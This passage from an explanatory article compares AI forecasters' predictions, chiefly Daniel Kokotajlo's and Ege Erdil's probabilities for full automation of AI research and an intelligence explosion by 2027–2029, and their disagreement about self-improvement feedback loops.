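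He disagrees only slightly with Kokotajlo about SAR. In a conversation that Patel published on 27 November, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research only "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might take until 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's probability is just above 50% and the other forecaster's is somewhat below it, so the outcome in 2027 will do little to show which of them was better calibrated.

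Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed more in the same conversation. The question was whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, a milestone closer to TED-AI than to SAR. Patel summarised Erdil's probability as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. Erdil himself said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years.

Erdil's doubt is about what happens after AI can do the research. Kokotajlo expects that better AI will make much better use of the same chips and data, that this will produce still better AI, and that the cycle will continue for a long time. He thinks current weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need, will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop is possible, but thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that it would continue through many orders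 of magnitude of improvement.

METR's results do not settle this disagreement. Anthropic's progress sped up while its computing power was growing, and people were still doing the most important parts of the research. Nobody has yet observed how far AI can improve itself with a fixed supply of chips.

Erdil's dates have also moved much earlier since his debate with Kokotajlo in 2023. His median then for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. In November 2026 his median for full automation, which is not an identical milestone, was 2040. For 2027 he predicted AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
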